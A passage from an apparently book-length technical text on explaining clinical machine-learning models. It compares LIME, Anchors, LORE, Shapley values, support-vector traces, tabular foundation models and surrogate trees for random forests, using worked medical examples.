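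Using the hidden layers raised fidelity by 1.7 percentage points for ER status and 0.1 points for tumour type, but more than doubled the number of rules. The fidelities for tumour type are also less impressive than they look. The network in this comparison was right for 91.2% of patients, so a rule that called every tumour ductal would have agreed with it at least 82.5% of the time. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take ECLAIRE's better ranking of patients by tumour type as a sign of higher fidelity, but the ranking score compares the rules with the true types, not with the network.

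Using the hidden layers helped far more in an artificial test. The class depended on whether exactly one of two variables was above 0.5, and eight other variables were irrelevant. Neither variable predicts the class alone, so a tree that chooses one split at a time has no good basis for choosing the first. The pedagogical method found no rules and matched the network on 53% of cases, while ECLAIRE reached 91.4%. Looking inside a network is thus most worthwhile when its decision depends on such combinations, but a doctor usually cannot know beforehand whether it does.

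Rules about single inputs would be of little use for medical images, because each input is only the brightness of one pixel. *From explanation to intervention* applies a method called ERIC to networks used in radiology. ERIC builds its rules from the network's internal image filters instead, and reduces each filter's response to yes or no. This makes the rules shorter but discards the strength of the response, and someone still has to work out what each filter detects.

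### What support vectors reveal

A support vector machine has a different kind of exact trace, which consists of past patients. Training gives a weight of zero to most cases that are easy to classify. The cases that keep a positive weight are the support vectors, and they lie close to the boundary between the classes or on the wrong side of it. To classify a new patient *x*, the model computes

score = *b* + the sum over all support vectors *i* of *aᵢ* · *yᵢ* · *K(xᵢ, x)*

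Here *aᵢ* is the weight of past patient *i*, and *yᵢ* is +1 if that patient had the disease and −1 if not. *K* is the kernel, a function that for many models measures how similar two patients are, and *b* is a constant. A positive score means disease. A hypothetical model with four support vectors and a constant of zero might classify a patient like this:

| Past patient | Diagnosis | Weight | Similarity | Contribution |
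|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disease | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| 2 | Disease | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| 3 | Healthy | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 4 | Healthy | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Score | | | | +0.2 |

The table shows the doctor that the patient's resemblance to past patient 1 contributed most to the result, but not in what respect the two are alike. The widely used Gaussian kernel adds up the squared differences between two patients across all their measurements and converts the total into a single similarity score. Once age and blood pressure are on a common scale, a similarity of 0.6 could come from the same moderate difference in either one.

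Support vectors are also not typical examples of their class. Past patient 1 may be a borderline case, or may even have the wrong diagnosis in the records, so the explanation "you resemble this patient, who had the disease" may sound more convincing than it should.

Real models also have many more than four support vectors. Every training case that the finished model misclassifies is a support vector. The support vector machine in the leukaemia example misclassified 23% of its validation cells. If the other 2,550 cells in the sample were all used for training and it misclassified the same share of them, it would have almost 600 support vectors from those errors alone. A sum with that many terms is exact but too long to read, and a list of only the five largest contributions may leave out most of the score.

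The exception is a linear kernel, which multiplies the two patients' values for each measurement and adds up the products. The model's whole sum then simplifies to a formula with one weight per measurement, which is the same for every patient. With six blood markers, a specialist could read that formula directly.

### How tabular foundation models reach a prediction

Some recent networks also classify patients by referring to past cases. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many different tables. Given a new table of patients with known diagnoses and one patient without, it predicts the missing diagnosis with no further training. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used 49 classification data sets to study how three of these models, TabPFNv2, Mitra and TabICLv2, make their predictions. The three are about equally accurate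 but work differently.

TabPFNv2 behaves as if it takes a weighted vote among the patients in the table. Like the other two, it relies on attention, an operation that weights each row of the table when the network processes a new patient. In a late layer, most of the weight falls on a few rows. Adding up the weights for each diagnosis gave probabilities that correlated with the model's own at 0.89 on average. The correlation was about 0.98 on a diabetes table and two breast cancer tables, but averaged 0.80 on tables with ten classes. To test whether the model depends on these weights, Biloš and colleagues made them all equal. Accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the same as always guessing the most common class.

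Mitra appears to use a similar vote, though the match is looser. For TabICLv2, the vote fails, with an accuracy of 47% against the model's own 86%. A better rule averages the network's internal representations of the patients in each class and assigns the new patient to the class with the nearest average. This rule was 85% accurate for TabICLv2 but only 52% accurate for TabPFNv2. An explanation that fits one of these models may therefore be wrong for another that is just as accurate.

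The simple rules also helped predict which changes to the data would make the models less accurate. Replacing each value in a column with its rank keeps the order of the patients but changes the distances between them. This lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points for TabICLv2 and about 8 for TabPFNv2, but it hardly affected Mitra, which already converts values into a form of rank.

Biloš and colleagues write that such rules are "not claims about internal computation", which is more accurate than their earlier statement that a rule reveals "what each model actually computes". Making the weights equal showed that TabPFNv2 needs that attention layer, but it did not show that the vote is all the model computes. Replacing the model with the vote lowered average accuracy by five points, even though the rule passed the study's four tests of faithfulness on 40 of the 49 data sets. An exact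 trace would have to include every operation in a network with more than seven million parameters.

A doctor using TabPFNv2 could still list the past patients with the most weight and their diagnoses. As with support vectors, the list would not show why the model matched them with the new patient. Those patients may not even have measurements similar to the new patient's, since ordinary distance between patients explained only about a fifth of the variation in the weights. The list could also depend on the order of the spreadsheet's columns. Changing that order altered accuracy by up to eight points on some data sets, so some patients must have been classified differently even though their values were the same. Released versions reduce this effect by averaging over several column orders, so a complete account of one prediction has to combine several sets of weights.

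## Approximating the model around one patient

When an exact trace is too long to read, or a manufacturer keeps the model's internals secret, one can still run the model on altered versions of the patient's data and record how the output changes. A local surrogate summarizes those results in a short explanation. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Knab, Marton and colleagues counted more than 21,000 papers that cite the original LIME article (*Which LIME should I trust?*, 2025).

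### How LIME works

Suppose the model *f* predicts a risk for the patient *x*. LIME explains the prediction in four steps:

1. Generate altered copies of the patient by changing some of her values and keeping others.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the predicted risk.
3. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the patient.
4. Fit a simple model to the recorded risks, usually a linear formula with a few variables, so that the closest copies count most.

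The doctor sees the weights in the formula. A positive weight counts as evidence for the predicted class and a negative one as evidence against it. Formally, Ribeiro and colleagues choose the simple model *g* that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L is the sum, over all copies *z*, of πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

*D* is the distance between the copy and the patient, and the kernel width σ sets how fast the copy's weight falls with distance. The simplified description *z′* records for each variable whether the copy keeps the patient's value. Ω penalises complexity. With a limit of *K* variables, it is zero for formulas within the limit and infinite for longer ones. Trying every set of *K* variables would take too long, so LIME first selects *K* variables with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least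 squares.

Each part of this objective is a choice that the user makes or leaves to the software. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the standard program for tables of measurements, which has these settings:

| Choice | Usual setting |
|---|---|
| Simplified description | Whether a value lies in the same quarter of the training data as the patient's |
| Sampling of copies | Each variable separately, with all four quarters equally likely |
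| Number of copies | 5,000 |
| Distance | Number of variables on which the copy lies in a different quarter |
| Kernel width | Square root of 0.75 times the number of variables |
| Type of simple model | Linear |
| Number of variables shown | Set by the user |

These settings make LIME much less local than its name suggests. With *d* variables, a copy that lies in a different quarter from the patient on *m* of them gets a weight of exp(−m / 1.5d). A copy that differs on every variable therefore still has a weight of 0.51, compared with 1 for a full match. Full matches are rare: with ten variables, each copy has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being one, so the 5,000 copies probably include none. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) also describes the sampled neighbourhood as more global than local, but adds that the weighting counterbalances this. The weighting does so only weakly at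 the usual width.

Two patients in the same quarter on every variable get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the model gives them different risks. Because the program draws each variable separately, it can also create patients who could not exist, such as one whose diastolic blood pressure is higher than her systolic pressure. The model's outputs for these impossible patients affect the explanation like any others.

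In LIME's favour, Garreau and von Luxburg also found that if the model is linear, LIME's weights are proportional to the model's own and are about zero for variables the model ignores. Even then, the weights depend on the number of bins. In one experiment with a linear model, dividing each variable into five bins instead of four brought all the weights close to zero for a case with middling values.

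### How sampling can reverse the answer

Let *x* be a blood marker that is dangerous when too low or too high, and suppose the model's risk score is (x − 5)². The patient's value is 6, so a slightly lower value would reduce her score. To keep the arithmetic simple, we leave out the bins and fit an ordinary straight line to the copies.

If the copies lie symmetrically around 6, writing *x* = 6 + *u* gives a score of 1 + 2*u* + *u*². The *u*² term is the same on both sides of the patient, so it doesn't affect the slope of the line, which is +2. If the copies instead spread evenly from 0 to 8, their centre is 4. Writing *x* = 4 + *v* gives a score of 1 − 2*v* + *v*², and the slope is −2.

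A doctor who sees the second line might conclude that raising the marker would help this patient, when the model predicts it would harm her. The line is calculated correctly, but it describes the overall trend between 0 and 8, not the model's behaviour near 6.

Weighting the copies by closeness corrects this only if the kernel is narrow enough. With copies spread evenly from 0 to 8 and weights of exp(−(x − 6)² / σ²), the slopes are:

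| Kernel width σ | Slope |
|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 |
| 2 | +1.0 |
| 4 | −0.9 |
| No weighting | −2.0 |

Garreau and von Luxburg saw a similar reversal in a model trained on wine data, where one variable's weight changed sign with the kernel width. They recommend wide kernels because all the weights shrink towards zero when the kernel is very narrow. But for a curved model like this one, a wide kernel produces a stable answer with the wrong sign. It is safer to try several widths and distrust any variable whose weight changes sign.

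### Anchors

Anchors, a later method by LIME's inventors, produces a rule instead of weights. The patient must meet the rule, and the model's output should rarely change among copies that also meet it. For a rule *A* and a distribution *D* from which the program draws copies, *MAnchors* (2025) defines two measures:

- Precision is the probability that *f(z)* = *f(x)* for a copy *z* drawn from *D* that meets *A*.
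- Coverage is the probability that a copy drawn from *D* meets *A*.

The program estimates a rule's precision from a sample and adds conditions until the precision exceeds a threshold such as 95%, at a confidence level the user sets. It should then choose the passing rule with the greatest coverage, but according to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard software chooses the shortest one, since shorter rules tend to cover more cases.

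Whether a rule meets the precision threshold depends on which patients the program samples, as the five-tree forest described earlier shows. The forest classified a 72-year-old with a lactate of 3.1 and a systolic pressure of 95 as high risk. Among patients with a lactate above 2.5, it predicts high risk for everyone who is over 60 or has a pressure below 90. Suppose the program draws ages and pressures from a geriatric ward where 96% of patients are over 60. The rule "lactate above 2.5" then has a precision of at least 96% and meets the threshold. In a general hospital, half the patients might be over 60 and a tenth of the others have a pressure below 90. The same rule would then have a precision of 55% and fail.

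Both hospitals use the same forest, and only their copies of it differ. A doctor applying the ward's rule to a 50-year-old with the same lactate and pressure would expect a high-risk result, but the forest classifies that patient as low-risk. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) treats precision as a probability of robustness, not as proof that the output cannot change. The sufficient reason found earlier, lactate above 2.5 and age above 60, does provide that proof.

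### LORE

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, introduced LORE, which also shows what would have to change for a different result. It works as follows:

1. Start with identical copies of the patient. Over ten generations, swap values between copies, change some at random and keep the best copies. A good copy is close to the patient but not identical to her.
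2. Do this once for copies that the model puts in the patient's class and once for copies that it puts in the other class, so that each makes up half of the final set.
3. Fit a decision tree to the model's outputs on all these copies.
4. Read the patient's path through the tree as the rule for her result.
5. Among the paths that lead to the other class, keep those with the fewest conditions that she does not meet. These are the counterfactual rules.

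For the 72-year-old, the local tree might predict high risk if lactate is above 2.5 and age is above 60, and low risk otherwise. The rule explaining her prediction would then be correct, and the counterfactual rules would predict low risk if her lactate were 2.5 or less, or if she were 60 or younger. Both counterfactual rules match the forest at her blood pressure of 95, but below 90 the forest can predict high risk in either case. If few of the copies had blood pressure that low, the tree would have had little data from which to learn this.

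Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on data about credit, reoffending and income. The local tree gave the same class as the black box for 96% of the people whose results it was meant to explain. On counterfactual cases, made by changing a person's values to meet a counterfactual rule, their classes matched only 59% of the time on average. So a statement such as "the model would have classified you differently if your lactate had been 2.4" could easily be false. Running the black box on the changed values is an easy way to check the statement before anyone talks to the patient.

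A high score on the generated copies is weaker evidence because LORE balances the two classes and keeps the copies close to the patient. The score therefore does not show how often the rule would hold among real patients. State and colleagues similarly say that reasoning with a surrogate tree depends on how closely the tree matches the black box.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the patient's values, and the winnings are the difference between her predicted risk and the average prediction. Let *v(S)* be the expected prediction when only the variables in the set *S* are known. With *M* variables, the Shapley value of variable *i* is

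φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the variables in *S* come before *i*. The value is therefore the average change in the prediction when *i* becomes known, over all orders.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, give an example with fever and cough. A model's risk score is 90 for a patient with both symptoms, 10 for cough alone and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 25. Knowing only that a patient has a cough raises the expected score to 50, and knowing only that she has a fever raises it to 45. For a patient with both:

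- Cough gets half of (50 − 25) + (90 − 45), which is 35.
- Fever gets half of (45 − 25) + (90 − 50), which is 30.

Together, cough and fever account for the full difference of 65. Unlike Shapley values, path contributions would wrongly give cough 25 points and fever 40 if the tree split on cough first, even though cough has the larger effect on the score.

However, they depend on how the unknown values are filled in. The marginal version draws them from other patients regardless of the known values, while the conditional version uses only patients who share those values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two agree only if the variables are independent, which medical measurements rarely are.

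Suppose a model predicts a risk of 100% if lactate is high and 0% otherwise, and ignores blood acidity. Half the patients have high lactate, and exactly the same patients have acidic blood. For each of them, the prediction is 50 percentage points above the average. The marginal version attributes all 50 points to lactate. The conditional version attributes 25 to lactate and 25 to acidity, because either one can be inferred from the other. The conditional scores describe what can be inferred about the prediction from the measurements, but they could lead a patient to dispute an acidity reading that had no effect on her result.

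### What the tree-specific version computes

The number of sets in the formula doubles with each added variable, so 100 variables give more than 600 billion billion billion sets. Lundberg and colleagues found a shortcut for trees, called TreeSHAP. It follows the patient's branch at a split on a known variable, but follows both branches if the variable is unknown, weighting them by the shares of training patients who took each. It keeps track of all the sets at once, which let it explain a prediction by 1,000 trees with 100 variables in 0.08 seconds.

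The result is exact for those branch weights, but the weights depend on the order of the splits. Take 100 patients: 40 are older with high lactate, 10 younger with high lactate, 10 older with low lactate and 40 younger with low lactate. The predicted risk is 100% for the first group and 0% for everyone else, so the average is 40%. For a patient in the first group, the calculation depends on which variable the tree tests first:

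| | Split on lactate first | Split on age first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk, only lactate known | 80% | 50% |
| Expected risk, only age known | 50% | 80% |
| Credit to lactate | 45 points | 15 points |
| Credit to age | 15 points | 45 points |

Both trees make the same prediction for every patient. The tree's own order still affects the scores after averaging over all orders, because it has already shaped the expected risks. Sarpong and Commey distinguish this path-dependent version of TreeSHAP from an interventional one, which fills in missing values from a background group of patients. With these 100 patients as the background, the interventional version gives each variable 30 points for either tree. Anyone who reports TreeSHAP scores should therefore name the version and, for the interventional one, the background group.

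Even with a suitable version, a score per variable is not a sequence of decisions. Consider two models that use lactate and age, where each value is high for half the patients, independently of the other:

| | Both high | One high | Neither high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in model 1 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Risk in model 2 | 80% | 40% | 40% |

Both models have an average risk of 50%, and both assign 15 points to lactate and 15 to age for a patient with two high values. But model 1 adds the two effects, while model 2 raises the risk only if both values are high. If a hospital flags patients with a risk above 45%, correcting a falsely high lactate would leave this patient flagged under model 1 but not under model 2. The scores cannot show this difference because they leave out the conditions under which each variable matters. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports a related weakness in a model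 that uses different formulas in different regions, where both LIME and local Shapley values performed poorly at identifying the variables that mattered locally.

### Differences between runs

LIME and Anchors draw their copies at random, so running them again can change the explanation. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of LIME, although Ribeiro and colleagues had described their method as "fairly robust to sampling noise".

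The seriousness of the problem depends on the method and on how stability is measured. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, ran LIME repeatedly on eight data sets and compared the lists of weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists are proportional. With a linear surrogate, the average similarity was between 0.980 and 0.999. This suggests that the largest weights are stable, but changes in the small weights hardly affect cosine similarity, so a doctor who sees the top five variables might still see a different fifth one each time.

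Guidotti and colleagues compared the variables named in ten rules for the same person. They scored each pair of rules by dividing the number of variables the two shared by the number that appeared in either. For neural networks and support vector machines, Anchors scored between 0.32 and 0.79, and LORE between 0.69 and 0.87. Anchors' lowest score means that two of its runs shared only about a third of their variables.

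More copies or repeated runs reduce random variation. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), for instance, ran LIME 20 times for each patient it presented. Repetition does not correct a poor choice of sample, though. In the marker example, 20 large samples spread evenly from 0 to 8 would all give a slope close to −2.

### Disagreement between methods

Different methods can disagree even when random variation is negligible. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they often saw conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, a general-purpose Shapley method. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven variables, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in partly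 opposite orders for some defendants.

Random sampling is unlikely to explain much of this disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing appreciably, and with only seven variables they could compute the Shapley values from all 128 possible sets of variables. The methods do not always conflict. On images, the rankings by LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90.

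The methods often measure different things. In the marker example, the patient's marker value of 6 gives a score of 1, while the average score over marker values spread evenly from 0 to 8 is about 6.3. The marker's Shapley value is the difference, about −5.3. The local slope is +2, because raising the marker further would increase her score. Both numbers are correct, but a screen that labelled each as the marker's "effect" would show the doctor opposite signs.

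Practitioners have no agreed way to resolve such conflicts. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants had met them at work. Half of these relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, and about a third had no clear approach. It would be better to decide first what the doctor needs to know. If she wants to know how changing a measurement would affect the model's output, she can run the model with that change and needs neither method.

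### Repairs to LIME

Many variants of LIME change how it draws or weights the copies. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list several, including S-LIME, which adapts the number of copies to stabilise the result, and OptiLIME, which searches for a kernel width that balances stability with fidelity. DLIME uses clusters of cases instead of random sampling, so it gives the same explanation every time, but that explanation can still describe the model badly.

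Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that the linear formula is often the larger problem and replace it with a neural decision tree. They fit an ordinary tree to the weighted copies and convert it into a small neural network that starts from the same splits. They then replace each abrupt threshold with a gradual transition and train the network to match the black box more closely.

Fidelity here is R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. All the black boxes were neural networks with four hidden layers. On breast cancer data, R² was 0.527 for the linear surrogate, 0.686 for an ordinary tree and 0.785 for the neural decision tree. The linear surrogate's stability on the same data was 0.997, so it gave nearly the same explanation each time, but it missed almost half of the variation.

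The neural decision tree had the highest fidelity of the three on seven of the eight data sets. The exception was house prices, where it reached 0.713 and the linear surrogate 0.865. The tree was less stable than the linear surrogate on all eight, most clearly on handwritten digits, where its stability was 0.816 against 0.980. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation between runs could increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That would help only someone who compares the fidelity of several runs, and a doctor usually sees just one.

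The gradual transitions also make the surrogate harder to read, because several leaves can contribute to one patient's prediction, so a single path shows only part of the calculation.

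## Describing patient groups with rules

LIME, Anchors and LORE explain one patient at a time. A hospital that wants to know what kind of patient its random forest flags as high-risk needs rules for the whole cohort. It can fit a decision tree to the forest's predictions, extract trees or rules from the forest, or fit a tree to the patients' actual outcomes. Any of these can produce a rule such as "if lactate is above 2.5, the risk is high". *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that programs for finding the best tree could also build surrogates if one replaced the true labels with the model's outputs.

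Rules that describe a model's outputs can label a group of patients differently from rules that describe the patients themselves. Suppose missing a deterioration is much worse than a false alarm, so the hospital has set its forest to flag every patient with a predicted risk above 30%. Of the 100 training patients with a lactate above 2.5, the forest flags 90, but only 40 deteriorated. A tree fitted to the forest's predictions, called a global surrogate, would label this group high-risk because the forest flagged most of its members. A tree fitted to the outcomes, called a complementary rule model, would label it low-risk because most of its members did not deteriorate.

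Fitting the surrogate does not require outcomes, so the hospital can include recent patients whose outcomes are still unknown. High fidelity on patients left out of the fitting shows that the rules predict the forest's output for similar patients. *Artificial Representative Trees as Interpretable Surrogates for Random Forests* (Kronziel, 2024) notes that high fidelity does not guarantee that the surrogate makes the same decisions as the forest.

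If the complementary model classifies new patients with high balanced accuracy, that is evidence that the variables in its rules distinguish the groups, whether or not the forest uses them.

### Taking trees and rules from the forest

The simplest way to use the forest itself is to pick one of its trees. The most representative tree has the smallest average distance from the others, but there are several ways to measure distance. *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure based on how early each tree splits on each variable. A split counts 1 at the top level, 1/2 at the next and 1/4 at the one below. A variable's usage score is the sum of these amounts divided by the number of levels. The distance between two trees is the sum of the squared differences between their scores.

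Suppose one tree splits on lactate and then on age, another splits on age and then on lactate, and both predict high risk only if both values are high. Lactate scores 1/2 in the first tree and 1/4 in the second, while age scores 1/4 in the first and 1/2 in the second. The distance between the trees, which is the sum of the squared differences in these scores, is (1/2 − 1/4)² + (1/4 − 1/2)² = 1/8, although the trees make the same prediction for every patient. A distance based on predictions would be zero. The choice of the most representative tree can therefore depend on the distance measure.

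The chosen tree shows how one member of the forest voted, not how the forest reached its majority. It can also be misleading, because the algorithm that grows the forest considers only a random selection of the variables at each split. If all the selected variables are irrelevant, the tree may still split on one of them, even at the top, where a doctor would expect the most important variable.

An artificial representative tree is meant to avoid this problem. As Kronziel describes it, the program collects the forest's splits on important variables, tries each as a one-split tree and keeps the tree closest to the forest. It then adds one split at a time until no addition brings the tree closer. The resulting tree uses only splits from the forest but may not resemble any tree in it.

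One tree may also miss much of what a forest does. Kronziel and colleagues grouped the 500 trees of a forest into as many as ten clusters and took one representative from each. Larger sets of representatives generally matched the forest's predictions better, but randomly chosen trees often did about as well, which suggests that much of the gain came from averaging. A doctor using ten trees also has to read ten paths for each patient.

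Deng (2014), in *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees*, extracts rules instead of whole trees. He illustrates the method with a game in which a coach picks 10 of 20 players and the team wins if exactly one of players 1 and 2 is on it. Deng trained a forest of 100 trees on 100 simulated games and simplified it in four steps:

1. List the paths in the trees as sets of conditions. This gave 1,835 different sets.
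2. Give each set the result that was most common among the training games that met it, ignoring the class the trees had assigned.
3. Drop conditions that hardly affect the rule's error. One rule predicted a win if player 1 was in and players 2 and 19 were out. Without player 19, the rule still made no errors and its coverage rose from 16% to 24% of games.
4. Pick the rule with the lowest error, set aside the games it covers and repeat with the rest. Stop when the best remaining choice is a default rule, which simply predicts the most common result.

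The final list predicts a win if exactly one of players 1 and 2 is in, and a loss otherwise. This describes the game perfectly, but not necessarily the forest. A tree that tests player 19 may vote differently depending on whether he plays, yet step 3 removes him because he does not help predict the true result. In the lactate example, step 2 would turn "lactate above 2.5" into a low-risk rule, although the forest flags 90 of the 100 patients who meet that condition.

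Deng's own tests measured accuracy, not fidelity. His rule lists had significantly lower error than an ordinary decision tree on 13 of 20 data sets and significantly higher error on five.

| Procedure | Source of the conditions | Source of the class | What a rule is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree fitted to predictions | New search of the data | Forest's predictions | Which patients the forest puts in each class |
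| Most representative tree | One tree in the forest | The same tree | How that tree votes |
| Artificial representative tree | Splits in the forest | True outcomes | Which splits are typical of the forest, and what happened to the patients they separate |
| inTrees | Paths in the forest | True outcomes | Patterns in the records that the forest's paths helped to find |
| Tree fitted to true outcomes | New search of the data | True outcomes | What distinguishes the patients |

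### Explaining clusters through a classifier

Sometimes the groups have no true labels because a clustering algorithm created them. These algorithms sort patients by how similar their measurements are, without using a diagnosis or outcome. *GALACTIC* (2026), which presents a method for explaining clusters of time series, notes that some clustering algorithms have an explicit rule for assigning cases to clusters, while others only divide the cases already in the data.

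Researchers therefore often train a classifier to reproduce the clusters, then approximate the classifier with a simpler model that yields the rules. Both models can introduce errors. If the classifier matches the clusters for 92% of patients and the rules match the classifier for 90%, the rules may match the clusters for as few as 82%.

In *Physiologic phenotypes in blunt thoracic aortic injury*, Jenkins, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2026) used a classifier this way for patients with injuries to the body's main artery. They applied k-means, an algorithm that places each patient in the group with the nearest centre, to 11 measurements taken on admission from 1,375 patients. They named the three resulting groups Stable, Shock and Neurologically Compromised. They then left out patients missing more than half of the measurements and assigned the other 1,083 to the nearest centre. A boosted-tree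 classifier trained to reproduce these groups matched the assigned group for 91.7% of held-out patients.

Jenkins and colleagues explained the classifier with Shapley values. The average size of the contribution was 1.16 for systolic blood pressure, 0.87 for lactate and 0.85 for heart rate, but only 0.14 for the coma score, after which they had named the Neurologically Compromised group. They argue that the score matters less overall because it mainly separates that group from the others. This is doubtful given their own data. The score runs from 3 (deep coma) to 15 (fully alert), and both that group and the Shock group had a median of 14, with the middle half of patients between 3 and 15. The Shapley values were useful here because they helped show that the group's name is questionable.

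The classifier was not needed to explain the assignments, though, because k-means already provides an exact decision trace. Suppose that on a common scale the Stable centre has a blood pressure of 0.6 and a lactate of −0.5, and the Shock centre has −0.6 and 0.7. A patient has a blood pressure of −0.4 and a lactate of 0.1:

| | Squared distance from Stable | Squared distance from Shock |
|---|---|---|
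| Blood pressure | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Lactate | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Total | 1.36 | 0.40 |

She belongs to the Shock group, and the whole difference comes from her blood pressure. With 11 measurements and three centres, the full table would have 33 entries, few enough for a doctor to read.

Jenkins and colleagues also take the classifier's success as a sign that the groups are not artefacts of the clustering algorithm. This is weak evidence, because a classifier can often learn a division that k-means has imposed on data with no natural groups. The three groups overlap considerably, with a silhouette score (a measure of separation from −1 to 1) of 0.23. The death rates are better evidence that the grouping matters. They were 7.2% in the Stable group, 18.9% in the Shock group and 18.1% in the Neurologically Compromised group.

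Even a classifier that finds the right variables may not show what the members of a cluster have in common. In *Beyond Feature Importance*, Connor, Jurek-Loughrey and colleagues (2026) planted known patterns in 120 artificial data sets. In some, two variables rose together, while in others they moved in opposite directions. For every type of pattern, a random forest trained to recognise the cluster ranked, on average, at least 87.5% of the planted variables in the top places. But the ranking did not show how the variables were related, because two variables that rise together and two that move in opposite directions both appear as two high scores.

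### Rules fitted to another model's labels

A prediction model can also create the groups. In *Explainable AI enables clinical trial patient selection to retrospectively improve treatment effects*, Mellem, Kollada and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a trial in which 197 people with schizophrenia received either the drug paliperidone or a placebo. Each patient received only one of the two, so nobody could observe which patients would have done better on the drug. Mellem and colleagues therefore used a regression model to predict each patient's symptoms after six weeks on the drug and after six weeks on the placebo. They then set a cutoff on the difference between the two predictions to separate the 100 patients predicted to benefit most from the other 97.

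Rule lists fitted to these labels agreed with them for 74.1% of patients left out of the fitting, compared with about 50% for guessing. Most of the lists picked out patients who scored at least 3 on a 1-to-7 scale for uncooperativeness or for "disturbance of volition", a symptom that affects the will to act.

Such a list is a surrogate, even though it looks like a complementary rule model, because its labels are the outputs of another model. Mellem and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are only "relative ground-truth". The rules are evidence about the patients only to the extent that the regression is right.

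The trial allowed one check against real outcomes. Among the 87 patients selected by the rules, the difference between drug and placebo was 1.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 in the whole sample. However, the regression had used the six-week results of all 197 patients to create the labels, so this was not a test on new patients. The five rule lists from cross-validation also differed, although they mostly put the same patients in the same class. Depending on the list, a doctor could give a patient a different reason for the same label.

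### A comparison of 12 methods

Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 ways of describing a random forest:

- The most representative tree, the artificial representative tree and inTrees use parts of the original forest.
- A linear model and five types of tree learn from the forest's predictions. OC-CART is an ordinary decision tree, CTree and MOB choose variables with statistical tests, and GUIDE and SLIM can put a linear formula in each leaf.
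- SIRUS, Node Harvest and RuleFit also learn from the forest's predictions, but they grow new trees and combine rules from them in a weighted sum or average.

As a reference, the researchers added a complementary rule model, a decision tree fitted to the true outcomes. They tested the methods in 11 simulation settings, each repeated 100 times, and on 67 public data sets. Eight of the simulation settings and 28 of the public data sets had numerical outcomes, and the others had classes as outcomes. Each forest had 500 trees.

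Mairhöfer and colleagues scored each method's agreement with the forest in two ways. Prediction similarity compares the method's outputs with the forest's on test cases. Structural similarity compares the variables the method uses with those in the forest's individual trees, and it falls as the share of variables found in only one of the two rises. They also measured accuracy, size and running time, and in the simulations they checked whether each method used the variables that affected the outcome.

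No method was best at everything. On the public data sets, the leading methods were:

| Aim | Numerical outcomes | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Match the forest's predictions | SLIM | inTrees, then CTree and OC-CART |
| Match the variables in its trees | Most representative tree, then SIRUS | Most representative tree, then inTrees |
| Predict the true outcome | SLIM | inTrees |
| Keep the description short | Artificial representative tree | Artificial representative tree, with CTree similar |

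SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 data sets with numerical outcomes. In the three simulation settings with classes, the artificial representative tree had only two to five conditions, while the most representative tree had 25 to 76. The most representative tree also used most of the irrelevant variables in two of these settings, whereas inTrees used none.

A method could match the forest's predictions without matching its variables. In the simulations with linear effects, the linear model and GUIDE had the highest prediction similarity, but the linear model's structural similarity was low. GUIDE had no structural score because it produced a single linear formula with no splits. Linear surrogates were tested only on numerical outcomes, but RuleFit showed the same mismatch with classes in a simulation of Deng's team game, where it matched the forest's predictions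 best but had low structural similarity. In two settings with numerical outcomes, the most representative tree matched the forest's variables best but its predictions worst. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that prediction similarity alone does not justify treating a method's decisions as the forest's.

The structural score also has weaknesses. It compares each method with single trees, so the most representative tree is almost certain to score high, because it is itself a single tree, chosen because it uses much the same variables as the others.

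The score also doesn't measure how the variables combine, so shared variables do not show that a patient took the same path through both models. In one simulation with only two variables, ten methods got perfect scores because they used both, although some matched the forest's predictions better than others. For example, a forest might predict high risk if lactate is above 2.5 and age is above 60, while a surrogate predicts it if either condition holds. Both models use the same variables and thresholds, and both put a 72-year-old with a lactate of 3.1 in the high-risk group. If her lactate were actually 1.0, only the forest's prediction would change.

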